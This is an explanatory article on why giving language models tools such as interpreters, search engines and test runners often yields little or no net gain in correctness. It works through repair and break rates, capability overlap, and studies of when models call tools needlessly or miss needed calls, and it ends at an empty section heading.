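# Why adding external tools to a language model often fails to make its output more correct

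## What a tool is supposed to add, and how a gain is counted

A large language model is a program that takes in a sequence of words, code or other symbols and continues it piece by piece. On its own it cannot look up today's exchange rate, run a program or check whether a file exists, so developers connect it to tools. A tool is a program outside the model whose output is added to the text the model works from. Examples are search engines, calculators, test runners (which execute a software project's tests) and linters (which scan code for suspicious patterns without executing it). Developers usually expect tools to make the model's answers more correct. Controlled comparisons, in which the same model attempts the same tasks with and without the tool, often show a small improvement, sometimes none, and sometimes a loss.

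It seems reasonable to expect tools to make a language model's output more correct. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts the help that tools give into perception (collecting information from outside the model), action (changing something outside it) and computation. A model without tools can do neither of the first two, and language models have long been unreliable at complex calculation.

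### How a model works with a tool

The text that a model receives, called the prompt, contains the user's request, some general instructions, and a description of each tool. Each description gives the tool's name, its purpose, and the arguments it accepts. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, these descriptions count against the model's context limit, the maximum amount of text it can process at once.

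The model then produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that "the model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary software around the model, often called the harness, runs the tool, adds the output (the tool return) to the end of the text so far, and submits the whole text to the model again. In OpenAI's coding program Codex, this cycle repeats until the model produces a message to the user instead of another call (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The tool return therefore reaches the final answer only as additional text in the prompt, and nothing in the loop forces the model to follow it.

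For example, suppose a Python function, `last_items(items, n)`, should return the last n entries of a list, and its body is the single line `return items[-n:]`. This works for n = 2, but for n = 0 it returns the whole list, because minus zero is zero and so the slice starts at the beginning. A user reports the problem to a model that has tools for running shell commands and editing files. The model first calls the shell tool with a command that prints the source file, and the harness runs the command and appends the file's text to the model's context. The model then calls the editing tool to change the line to `return items[len(items) - n:]`. Its third call runs the project's two tests, one for n = 2 and one that the user has just added for n = 0. The tool return shows that both passed. The model makes no further calls and writes a final message saying that the bug is fixed.

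Most current models also write out intermediate steps before they call a tool or answer, which is known as chain-of-thought reasoning. In the example, the model could work through a list of three entries, find that for n = 0 the new slice starts at position 3, and conclude that the result is empty, without running any code. OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* describes models trained to use tools within their chain of thought. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups tool use with longer reasoning and repeated sampling as ways to use more computation on a question without changing the model. Any comparison should therefore test whether a tool improves on what the same model achieves by thinking for longer.

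Such a system is commonly called an agent. In September 2025, the developer Simon Willison settled on the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses the word only for systems in which the model directs the process, and uses "workflow" for those in which code written in advance fixes the order of steps. A workflow can run a linter on every answer, while an agent runs it only if the model calls it.

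### Correct output and output that passes a check

The repair in the example is wrong. When asked for the last five entries of a three-entry list, the original code sensibly returned all three, but the new code computes 3 − 5 = −2 and returns only the last two. The test runner accurately reported that both tests passed, but neither test covered a request for more entries than the list holds. An output is correct if it does what the task requires, and it can pass a check without doing so because the check covers only the conditions someone wrote into it.

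The gap between passing tests and being correct is large in practice. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects, counts an issue as resolved when the model's patch (its change to the code) passes the project's tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) generated more tests to find where passing patches behaved differently from the developers' own. Manual inspection of the suspicious cases showed that some of the patches were incorrect. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, found that project maintainers would decline to merge roughly half of the test-passing patches written by agents from mid-2024 to mid or late 2025. This standard is stricter than correctness, since a maintainer may reject a working patch for its style, and the agents couldn't respond to comments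 as a human contributor would. The result still suggests that a pass rate is a poor substitute for a judgement of quality.

Checks can also reject correct outputs. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that tests taken from real projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to validate one specific change. A different but correct solution may fail. So when a tool raises the share of outputs that pass, the share of correct outputs may have risen by more, by less, or not at all.

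### Six premises behind the expectation

Coding is where the case for tools looks strongest. In *Building effective agents*, Anthropic argues that agents suit it well because automated tests can verify code and the agent can use test results to try again, though it adds that human review remains crucial. Stated in full, the argument that adding a tool makes output more correct, and that an evaluation has shown this, needs six premises:

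1. The tool supplies something the model lacked.
2. The model calls the tool when the task needs it, and asks the right thing.
3. The tool return bears on whether the output is correct.
4. The model uses the return well.
5. The tool's presence costs nothing elsewhere.
6. The measured difference is due to the tool.

The faulty repair went wrong early in this list. The model ran the existing tests but never tested n = 5, and the results had no bearing on that case. Even if it had tested n = 5 and found two entries instead of the expected three, it would still have had to trace the fault to its own edit rather than to, say, the test.

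Developers tend to take the first premise for granted, though it is often doubtful. Wang and colleagues name translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis as tasks where tools had not helped much, because the available tool would usually be another neural network with little advantage over the model. Developers give coding agents code-search tools on the same premise, that the model lacks a map of the project and the tool provides one. Bellam (2026) tested this across nine models in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* and found that such tools help small models, but that the benefit shrinks with size because larger models already find the code on their own.

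A right answer after a tool call also doesn't show that the call mattered. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to name the material of a glove in a photograph. The agent writes and runs a short program, then answers. The program only reloads and displays the original photograph, without cropping or enlarging it, and a model without tools gets the answer right on the first attempt.

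The next sections cover the premises one by one. Three sections cover the premise that what a tool returns is relevant to correctness, because linters, test runners and search engines fall short of it in quite different ways.

### Repairs, breaks and the net gain

To count what a tool adds, an evaluator runs the same model on the same tasks with and without the tool, then compares the results task by task. Tasks the model gets right both times or wrong both times don't change the total number of correct answers. The total rises by one for each repair, a task the model gets right only with the tool, and falls by one for each break, a task it gets right only without the tool.

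Let *a* be the accuracy without the tool. Let the repair rate *r* be the share of answers wrong without the tool that become right with it, and the break rate *d* the share of answers right without the tool that become wrong with it. Wrong answers make up a fraction 1 − *a* of all tasks, so repairs add (1 − *a*)*r* to the accuracy. Right answers make up a fraction *a*, so breaks subtract *ad*. Hence:

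**net gain = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ad***

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any set of paired results, whatever caused the changes. For *a* strictly between 0 and 1 and *d* above zero, the gain is zero when the ratio of the repair rate to the break rate, *r*/*d*, equals *a*/(1 − *a*). Accuracy rises if the ratio is higher and falls if it is lower.

Suppose a tool repairs half of the wrong answers and breaks one right answer in twenty, so that *r* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.05. That sounds like a good tool. What it is worth depends heavily on the model it joins:

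| Accuracy without the tool | Added by repairs (points) | Lost to breaks (points) | Net gain (points) | *r*/*d* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 2.5 | +22.5 | 1 |
| 75% | 12.5 | 3.75 | +8.75 | 3 |
| 90% | 5 | 4.5 | +0.5 | 9 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 4.75 | −2.25 | 19 |

At fixed *r* and *d*, a stronger model gains less from the same tool because it has fewer errors to repair and more right answers at risk. The gain falls linearly with baseline accuracy, with slope −(*r* + *d*). Here, each additional point of accuracy without the tool reduces the gain by 0.55 points, and the gain reaches zero at a baseline of about 91%. Reitich (2026) notes in *Correction and Corruption* that at a baseline of 95%, a break rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, produces a loss even if the intervention repairs every error.

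So for a strong model, preventing breaks is usually more useful than increasing repairs. According to *HalluPrism* (2026), a one-point cut in the break rate adds more accuracy than a one-point rise in the repair rate when baseline accuracy is above 50%. At 90%, it adds nine times as much. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to models that revise a decision after learning that an expert disagrees. If 90% of first answers are right, a model that is twice as likely to revise a wrong answer as a right one still loses accuracy.

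The break-even condition can also be written as a baseline, *r*/(*r* + *d*), above which an intervention does harm. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) uses this form for models whose answers a user has challenged. On one set of questions, the small model OLMo-2 7B had an accuracy of 76.6%, above its break-even baseline of 74.2%, and the challenge lowered its accuracy by an estimated 1.2 points, although the margin of error includes zero. Qwen3-4B was more accurate, at 85.9%, but was still below its break-even baseline of 93.2%, because an intervention can help even a model with a high baseline if breaks are rare enough.

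That comparison is limited because the table holds *r* and *d* constant across models, whereas real models differ in both. *Rethinking Video Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) let models request closer looks at a video, and found that the weakest model repaired a smaller share of its errors and broke a larger share of its right answers than two stronger models did. A stronger model may therefore gain more from a tool than the table implies. The rates also vary within a single model. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that tool use tends to help when the model initially gives the right answer a low probability, and becomes harmful on average once that probability is high enough.

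A net change in accuracy doesn't show how many wrong answers a tool repaired or how many right answers it broke. *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026) compared two ways of giving a model feedback on its arithmetic. In the main pilot, the fuller version repaired five wrong answers and the narrower version repaired one, but the narrower version broke no right answers, and final accuracy differed by at most one question. Reitich discusses a published result in which GPT-4 fell from 191 to 183 correct answers out of 200 after being asked to review its own work. That drop of eight could mean no repairs and eight breaks, nine repairs and seventeen breaks, or anything in between. Telling these apart requires a record of whether each answer was correct before and after the review.

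The identity also shows which term each premise affects. A repair requires the first four to hold in turn: the tool has what the model lacked, the model calls it, the result is relevant to the error, and the model acts on that result. If each step succeeded in 80% of the cases that reached it, the repair rate would be only 41%. Breaks occur when the model accepts a misleading result, or when the tool's presence disrupts work that would otherwise have gone well. The last premise concerns *a*. If a poor prompt holds the model to 80% without the tool when a better one would have brought it to 88%, the evaluation overstates the tool's gain by eight percentage points.

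## Whether the tool supplies something the model lacked

Among tools, the code interpreter, a program that runs code the model has written and returns the output, probably has the best claim to adding something new. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) tried to prove in general terms that a model with an interpreter can reach solutions that the same model cannot produce in text alone.

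### What an interpreter puts within reach

Their first proof is about probability. Call a solution reachable if the model produces it with at least some small probability ε. Now take a problem whose solution contains a string of *m* random bits, which the model can obtain only by calling the tool. Without the tool the model has to guess the string, and it succeeds with probability 2<sup>−*m*</sup>. The probability of the whole solution shrinks by the same factor:

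**P(solution without the tool) = P(solution with the tool) × 2<sup>−*m*</sup>**

With 20 bits, the factor is about one in a million, so we can choose ε so that the solution is reachable only with the tool.

A model can, however, do ordinary calculation by writing out the steps in text. The second proof deals with such cases by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A method is feasible only if the prompt, the model's text and everything the tool returns fit within a fixed token budget. A Python loop takes a few dozen tokens whether it runs ten or ten million times. Writing out ten million checks at ten tokens each takes 100 million tokens. So for any budget, some problem is large enough that the program fits and the written-out steps don't.

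One of their examples of the method is a problem about polygons with *m* sides of one length and *n* sides of another, inscribed in a circle whose radius is the sum of the two lengths. The task is to count the pairs (*m*, *n*), with both numbers at most 100, for which such a polygon exists. The model reduced the geometry to a single equation by ordinary reasoning, then wrote a short program that tested all 10,000 pairs.

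Both proofs assume that a model with a tool can always do as well without using it as it did before. Lin and Xu show only that such a model can still give any text-only solution some probability above zero, which is weaker than keeping it above ε. A model that now tends to write programs may produce a good text solution less often. The token argument also requires the model to write a correct program and the interpreter to finish running it. The budget measures tokens, not running time, so a search that would run for a century counts the same as one that takes a second.

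The second proof also compares methods rather than answers. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 10 million one at a time is impractical in text, but the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives 50,000,005,000,000 in one line. Lin and Xu would treat the formula as a different strategy, so their theorem does not establish whether the model without the tool fails the problem.

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to use a Python interpreter on 10,000 mathematics problems. They then tested it on 512 of the hardest problems from a competition-level collection, with 256 attempts at each and at most 16,384 tokens per attempt. With the interpreter, the model solved 82.0% of the problems at least once, compared with 68.4% for the model without it. 15.4% of the problems were solved only with the interpreter, and 1.8% only without it. The model with the interpreter was ahead by about nine percentage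 points even on the problems least suited to computation. These results count a problem as solved if any of the 256 attempts succeeded, so they don't show how often a model with the tool succeeds.

This is good evidence that the interpreter extended what a small model could do, but the baseline seems to be Qwen3-8B without the additional training, so the training may account for some of the gain. On a single attempt, the model with the interpreter succeeded only 51.3% of the time. Even on the problems it could solve at all, it failed in more than a third of its attempts.

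### Handing the model the right number

In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when a model does receive the value it lacked. They asked four reasoning models to predict the output of 427 Python programs, with various inputs, without running the code. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model and the type of input. Calculation errors were the most common cause of failure. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash evaluated 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 and carried the error into later steps.

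The researchers sampled these calculation errors and found where each one occurred. They wrote a line of Python to compute the right value, ran it, and gave the model the result along with the sound part of its reasoning. The model then finished the task again. Overall, this procedure repaired 59% of the errors. Errors fell from 82 to 36 for Gemini 2.5, from 131 to 56 for Claude 4 Sonnet, from 155 to 57 for DeepSeek-R1, and from 71 to 32 for a small OpenAI model, which the paper calls GPT-4o mini in its results and o4-mini elsewhere.

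The other 41% of errors remained because the model failed to work the returned value into its reasoning, had also misread a loop or a branch (which a correct number couldn't fix), or made a new mistake later.

These conditions are close to ideal for a tool, because a person decided when to call it and what to ask, and it always returned the correct value. The study also reports no run in which the models retried without the computed value, so a second attempt alone might have fixed some of the errors.

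Repairing 59% of the calculation errors would improve accuracy only slightly, because the models were already mostly right. By Abdollahi and colleagues' counts, calculation errors spoiled about 670 of the 17,080 predictions on valid inputs. Repairing 59% of those errors would raise accuracy by about 2.3 percentage points, provided that the repairs introduced no new errors.

### Capability overlap

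A count of correct answers after tool calls includes both problems that the tool helped the model solve and problems that the model would have solved anyway. Among the cases where a tool appears to help, capability overlap is the share that the model also solves without it. The rest, which the model solves only with the tool, form the tool-only set.

If every problem solved with the tool counts as apparently helped, the overlap follows from the accuracy *a* without the tool, the repair rate *r* and the break rate *d*.

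**overlap = *a*(1 − *d*) / [*a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*r*]**

The numerator is the share of tasks the model gets right both with and without the tool, and the denominator is its accuracy with the tool. A tool with a high overlap can still be useful, so the overlap needs to be read alongside the baseline accuracy. For the example tool in the previous section, with *r* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.05, the overlap is 66% at a baseline accuracy of 50% and 94% at a baseline of 90%.

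Guo and colleagues, who described the agent that merely redisplayed a photograph of a glove, measured overlap for Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two agents that answer questions about images. Both can write code to crop or enlarge the image or do a calculation, and then continue from the result. The researchers compared each agent with two alternatives that had no tools. One was the same agent, instructed not to write code. The other was a "pure-text reasoner", which they trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on DeepEyesV2's training questions after rewriting the worked answers to remove the tool calls.

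The tests covered 15 benchmarks of real-world images, text in images, charts, and mathematics. Neither agent consistently did better with its tools. On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with pictures, DeepEyesV2 scored 72.5% with tools and 73.8% without, while the pure-text reasoner scored 74.6%. At least one of the two tool-free alternatives also solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools available, and 96.0% of those that Thyme did.

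These percentages are weaker evidence against the tools than they appear, because two alternatives together cover more problems than one. When DeepEyesV2 was compared only with itself under the instruction not to write code, the overlap was about 85% on the questions where it called a tool, based on the study's outcome counts.

Thyme's figure has a different weakness, which is that Thyme rarely used its tools. It called one on 804 questions, while DeepEyesV2 called one on 28,144 questions from the same benchmarks. Thyme answered nearly 17,000 questions correctly, so at least 95% of its correct answers involved no tool call. It is therefore unsurprising that a version without tools also answered most of the same questions correctly.

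The outcomes on questions where the agents did call a tool are more informative. The table compares each agent with the same agent told not to write code.

| Questions on which the agent called a tool | Right both ways (%) | Wrong both ways (%) | Repaired (%) | Broken (%) | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2, all | 52.3 | 29.0 | 9.3 | 9.4 | −0.1 |
| – real-world images | 59.1 | 24.8 | 9.0 | 7.2 | +1.8 |
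| – text in images | 69.7 | 20.4 | 3.7 | 6.2 | −2.5 |
| – charts | 68.1 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 6.8 | +0.6 |
| – mathematics and logic | 39.8 | 37.1 | 11.4 | 11.6 | −0.2 |
| Thyme, all | 71.3 | 20.3 | 4.5 | 4.0 | +0.5 |

The repaired and broken columns give shares of all these questions, but tools repaired 24% of just the answers that DeepEyesV2 got wrong without them and broke 15% of those it got right. The two effects cancelled out because it was right more often than wrong without tools. Some of the changes are probably due to chance, since an agent may answer the same question differently on a second run. Guo and colleagues report that benchmark scores moved by up to 1.3 points between repeated runs, and scores don't show changes to individual answers that cancel out.

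### Whether the returned result did the work

DeepEyesV2 did score higher with tools on some benchmarks. On ChartQA, which asks about charts, it scored 88.1% with tools and 83.3% without. On TreeBench, a test of detailed visual perception, it scored 41.5% with tools and 33.1% without. The code probably returned information that the agent had failed to extract from the image.

Guo and colleagues tested that interpretation by editing the agents' recorded work before the final answer. In the format-only condition, they kept the tool call but replaced its result with an empty placeholder. This resembles a no-op tool, which the model can call but which returns nothing useful. In the result-only condition, they deleted the call and kept the result.

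When its tool calls returned empty results, DeepEyesV2 still scored 87.1% on ChartQA and 39.0% on TreeBench, so most of its gain on both benchmarks remained without any information from the tool. When it had the results but not the calls, it scored 80.2% and 34.1%. Writing the code may have helped, as writing out intermediate steps does. An agent trained to write code may also do unusually badly when told not to, which would make the version without tools look weaker than it should.

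The results were different on MathVerse, a set of diagram-based mathematics problems. DeepEyesV2 scored 52.2% with its tools, 48.6% without them and 48.0% with empty results, so the returned values do seem to have mattered there. Thyme's scores mostly changed little under either edit, but it made so few tool calls that the edits could affect little.

The researchers also had another model label what each tool call had contributed, and checked 40% of the labels by hand. For DeepEyesV2, 64% of the calls on real-world images failed or contributed nothing. On text in images, a similar share only confirmed what the agent had already concluded. Even where the label was "genuine contribution", meaning that the result was new, correct and properly used, DeepEyesV2 solved 60% of the problems without tools, and Thyme solved 79%.

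How far this extends to other agents is uncertain. Guo and colleagues studied two image agents, and the text-only reasoner they used for comparison has 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Its training also differed from the agents' in more than the lack of tool calls, because a different model rewrote the worked answers and the researchers filtered the questions. The study's method of measurement is persuasive, but the results don't show that a stronger agent would gain as little from an image-cropping tool.

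### Tools that another model wrote

What a tool supplies also depends on who made it. Web agents operate websites by clicking and typing. Developers can give them tools, such as a function that searches a shop's orders, that replace a series of clicks with one call. Some are interfaces that people wrote for the website, and others are programs that a language model made by exploring the site and saving useful sequences of actions.

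*The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds. The study, largely from Microsoft Research, ran five models in three existing agent frameworks, with and without each framework's tools. The table gives success rates on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites.

| Model using the tools | WALT: tools by GPT-5-mini (%) | SkillWeaver: tools by GPT-4o (%) | Hybrid-Agent: tools by people (%) |
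|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.9 → 50.9 | 39.2 → 37.4 | 36.5 → 49.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.2 → 46.0 | 26.0 → 27.3 | 19.3 → 38.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 44.5 → 46.6 | 32.8 → 30.4 | 26.2 → 42.7 |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 35.3 → 40.2 | 23.6 → 22.9 | 16.6 → 31.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.4 → 28.6 | 11.0 → 13.1 | 10.1 → 22.5 |

Model-written tools helped consistently only when the model using them was clearly weaker than the model that wrote them. In WALT, the three models that scored below GPT-5-mini without tools gained on both benchmarks, while GPT-5 lost a little on both. In SkillWeaver, only GPT-5-nano gained on both. Lou and colleagues describe this as distillation, in which the tool passes some of a stronger model's ability on to a weaker one, so a model that already has the ability gains little.

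Many of these differences are small, and two points on WebArena is only about fifteen tasks. Lou and colleagues also had to infer from a default setting in WALT's code that GPT-5-mini had written its tools. The pattern is more convincing because of a further experiment, in which they kept the models using the tools fixed and had GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 write new tools for one website in each of the two frameworks. GPT-5-nano improved with every set of tools. GPT-5-mini improved on both sites only with GPT-5's tools. On a forum site, GPT-4o's tools cut GPT-5's success rate from 47.4% to 37.7%, while GPT-5's own tools raised it by about one task, to 48.2%.

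GPT-5 did benefit from the weaker model's work when Lou and colleagues turned SkillWeaver's programs into written instructions. It did better with the instructions than with the programs or with neither. They suggest that a strong model can follow part of an instruction and revise or ignore the rest, whereas a program runs as written. GPT-5-nano didn't benefit from the instructions in the same way.

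The human-made tools raised every model's success rate by 12 to 20 points, but from a poor baseline. Hybrid-Agent worked from long, unedited text descriptions of each page and had no screenshots, while WALT used screenshots and a tidier description. All five models scored higher in WALT with no tools than in Hybrid-Agent with them. The comparison is rough because the sets of tasks differed slightly, but it suggests that much of the tools' benefit came from making up for a poor view of the page, and that a better view would have provided that benefit without them.

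### Tasks where something really is missing

Long exact computation is the best-documented case of a tool supplying something the model lacked. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested twelve models on puzzles that involve putting a row of items into a given order by swapping neighbours. A single wrong swap spoils the solution. On puzzles needing more than 20 swaps, the models solved between 17% and 42% by reasoning in text. With a program that finds an exact solution, they solved between 76% and 94%.

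The reason is that small errors accumulate. If the chance of a slip at step *i* is ε₀ + *ci*, the chance of completing *m* steps without one is at most

**exp(−*m*ε₀ − *cm*(*m* + 1)/2)**

For GPT-4o, the fitted values were ε₀ = 0.02 and *c* = 0.001. They predict accuracies of about 78% at 10 steps, 50% at 22, 34% at 30 and 10% at 50, close to those the researchers observed. Telling the models to reason longer raised accuracy by about one point. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well keep track for longer, but with any steady rate of slips, accuracy eventually falls in the same way.

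The solver in this experiment was in effect an oracle, a tool that always returns the right answer, so the gain is an upper limit on what a less reliable tool would bring. The remaining failures, between 6% and 24%, occurred when the model formatted the request or copied out the solution. Weaker models made more of these errors.

More recent models show the same dependence on difficulty. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on puzzles such as colouring a network so that no two linked points share a colour, or showing that no such colouring exists. In one condition, the models could run Python and general-purpose constraint solvers for up to eight rounds. On the hard set, the tools raised GPT-5.5's score from 66.9% to 80.9%. On the easy set, GPT-5.5's score rose only from 87.6% to 91.7%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 82.7% to 71.8%.

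GPT-5.5 gained more from tools on the hard puzzles than on the easy ones largely because it had more errors to fix. Tools cut its errors by a net 42% on the hard puzzles and 33% on the easy ones, so they were nearly as effective on the easy puzzles. The way the hard set was built also favours tools, because it includes only puzzles that at least one leading model had failed.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most from tools, rising from 18.5% to 70.5% on the hard set. It ran without extended thinking, and Pati and colleagues conclude that tools and longer reasoning can partly replace each other. Extended thinking might therefore have produced some of the same gain without tools. The gain also took several rounds of writing and correcting code. When the researchers cut off the recorded attempts after four rounds instead of eight, some models lost up to 37 points.

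Private data are a simpler case. Lin and Xu extend their argument informally to search engines and databases, without an experiment, and their first proof fits these tools better than it fits arithmetic. The random string in that proof is like an eight-digit order number that a shop assigns at random. A model without access to the shop's records has one chance in 100 million of guessing a particular customer's number, however much it reasons.

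Whether a model needs a tool for live facts can depend on how accurate the answer must be. A model can't work out this morning's exchange rate, but it may remember a recent one that is close enough for planning a holiday, though too inaccurate for settling an invoice. Private or recent facts may also already be in the prompt. If the user has pasted in a contract, a tool that fetches the same contract adds no information.

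## Whether the model calls the tool when needed and asks the right thing

Even a tool that has exactly what the model lacks repairs nothing unless the model calls it with a suitable request. The model can go wrong here in four ways:

- It calls a tool without needing one, such as a calculator for 20 + 20.
- It doesn't call a tool that it needs. Asked about temperatures in Tokyo, the very small model Granite-4.0-350M replied that it had no access to weather data, although its prompt listed a weather tool.
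- It chooses the wrong tool. For example, it sends a question about flu to a tool that searches online forums when another searches medical journals.
- It sends the right tool a wrong input. Gemma-4-E2B requested a Bitcoin price in "USD" where the tool's definition had "usd", and a case-sensitive tool would reject that.

The Tokyo and Bitcoin cases come from *TOUMAII* (Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 4.5 million responses in which small models departed from a reference tool call.

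### Which questions need a tool

Whether a question needs a tool depends on the model. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four small models answer each question ten times without tools. They counted a tool as necessary for a model if any of its ten answers was wrong. They then offered the models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. The table, calculated from their counts, shows how often each model called the tool.

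| Model | Arithmetic, tool needed (%) | Arithmetic, not needed (%) | Facts, tool needed (%) | Facts, not needed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76 | 45 | 32 | 18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30 | 15 | 40 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26 | 14 | 43 | 21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25 | 31 | 26 | 17 |

Whether a model needed the tool had only a small effect on whether it called it. Apart from Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, every model missed more than half of the calls it needed, and Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator more often on problems it could already solve than on those it couldn't. However, the standard for need is strict, since a model that answers a question correctly nine times out of ten still counts as needing the tool. Increasing the number of attempts from five to fifteen raised the average share of arithmetic problems that counted as needing a tool from 26% to 35%. Some of the missed calls were therefore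 on questions the model would usually answer correctly without the tool.

A model that fails to call a tool when it needs one misses a chance to correct a wrong answer, while a needless call can't improve an answer that was already right and may make it wrong.

### Calls that the model did not need

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) measured needless calls in a wider range of models, including several leading ones. Each model answered 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems eight times without tools. A problem counted as simple for a model if at least half of that model's eight answers were right, and as complex otherwise. The models then tried the problems again with an optional Python interpreter. On average, they called it 0.93 times per simple problem and only slightly more often per complex one.

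The table shows accuracy without and with the interpreter for the six leading models. The last column combines the two groups in proportion to their size.

| Model | Calls per simple problem | Simple (%) | Complex (%) | All problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 99.3 → 95.0 | 11.2 → 17.0 | 95.3 → 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 99.3 → 94.2 | 9.0 → 20.1 | 96.3 → 91.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 98.0 → 86.5 | 11.9 → 62.9 | 85.2 → 83.0 |
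| GLM-4.6 | 0.09 | 95.2 → 90.2 | 26.1 → 54.5 | 89.2 → 87.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 96.4 → 79.7 | 16.9 → 52.8 | 85.5 → 76.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 | 71.0 → 72.8 | 23.4 → 68.5 | 36.4 → 69.7 |

Part of the drop on simple problems is regression to the mean, because the same eight attempts were used both to sort the problems and as the baseline. Lucky runs inflated the baseline scores on simple problems, and unlucky runs lowered them on complex problems. Even without the tool, a second round would probably have shown lower scores on the simple problems and higher scores on the complex ones. Combining the two groups removes this effect, and five of the six models still lost between two and ten points. The exception is Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 36% without the tool. That is so low for grade-school problems that its answers were probably formatted or graded incorrectly.

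Zeng and colleagues suggest that needless calls disturb the model's reasoning by adding text to its context. That can't fully explain the result for GPT-5.2, which lost 4.3 points on simple problems while calling the interpreter in at most one attempt in ten. Much of its loss probably came in attempts without any call.

They also report results from a standard test in which none of the available tools is relevant to the request. The leading models correctly made no call in 80.2% of cases on average, and open models in 62.5%.

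Zeng and colleagues test two possible causes of overuse. The first is that models misjudge what they can do without tools. The researchers measured ability as the share of correct answers among 1,024 attempts at each question without tools, then compared it with the number of tool calls. Calls did not become rarer as ability rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls even on problems it nearly always solved without tools, and often made none on those it almost never solved. The researchers then trained models on pairs of answers to prefer the one with fewer calls. Calls fell by 23% in Qwen3-8B and 83% in ReTool-32B, while accuracy rose by about one and three points respectively. This shows that training can reduce overuse, but it is weak evidence that misjudgment causes it, because training a model to prefer fewer calls should reduce them whatever the cause. The second suspected cause is the way developers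 reward models in training.

### Whether the model holds a signal of its own need

A model that calls tools at the wrong times may have no internal signal of what it can do, or it may have one that fails to influence its calls. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, looked for such a signal with a linear probe. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

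***p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)**

Here *h* is the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. *w* and *b* are the probe's fitted weights and offset, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Sun and colleagues fitted the weights on 900 tasks, each labelled by whether the model had failed it without tools.

The researchers tested the probe on 2,250 new tasks, which ranged from small sums to arithmetic with trillions, and from the capital of France to facts about invented places. Among pairs of tasks where the model failed one without tools and solved the other, the probe gave the failed task the higher score 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

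The researchers used the probe to choose how the model's reply began. If the probability was above a threshold, the reply began "I need to use a tool for this question"; otherwise it began with a statement that the model could solve the task directly. The model then wrote the rest. Averaged over six models, this cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. Telling a model that tools were expensive worked much less well. Qwen3-14B normally scored 93.7% with 2,211 calls. It scored 77.3% with 1,020 calls when given that instruction, and 92.4% with 1,227 calls when the probe was used.

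Results varied widely around the average. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% to 69.7%, while Llama-3.3-70B rose from 83.1% to 88.3%. For most of the models, the probe reduced the number of tool calls without making the answers more correct. It improved accuracy more when a model had been making too few calls. On tasks that needed three successive calls, the probe led Llama-3.3-70B to make 82% more calls, and accuracy rose from 62.4% to 80.3%.

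Cheng and colleagues largely agree. Their probes also detected need, though less well for factual questions than for arithmetic, probably because the wording of a factual question gives little clue to its difficulty. When a model made a needless call or missed a needed one, the probe had usually identified the need correctly. They call this the "knowing-doing gap". For Qwen3-8B, using the probe to force or block calls reduced these mistakes from 42% to 9% of arithmetic problems and from 30% to 20% of factual questions. These figures don't measure how many more answers were right.

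"Know" may be too strong a word for this. The researchers fitted the probes to a record of each model's failures, but nobody had trained the models on that record, so the probes' better results are unsurprising. A probe may also respond to visible signs of difficulty, such as the length of the numbers. Sun and colleagues checked this with a second probe, fitted only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At a similar number of calls, Qwen3-4B scored 82.2% with this probe and 84.8% with the original. Sun and colleagues accept that the original may rely partly on such signs. On six sets of ordinary factual questions, the original probe ranked only about 67% to 80% of pairs correctly.

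### Choosing the tool and filling in the request

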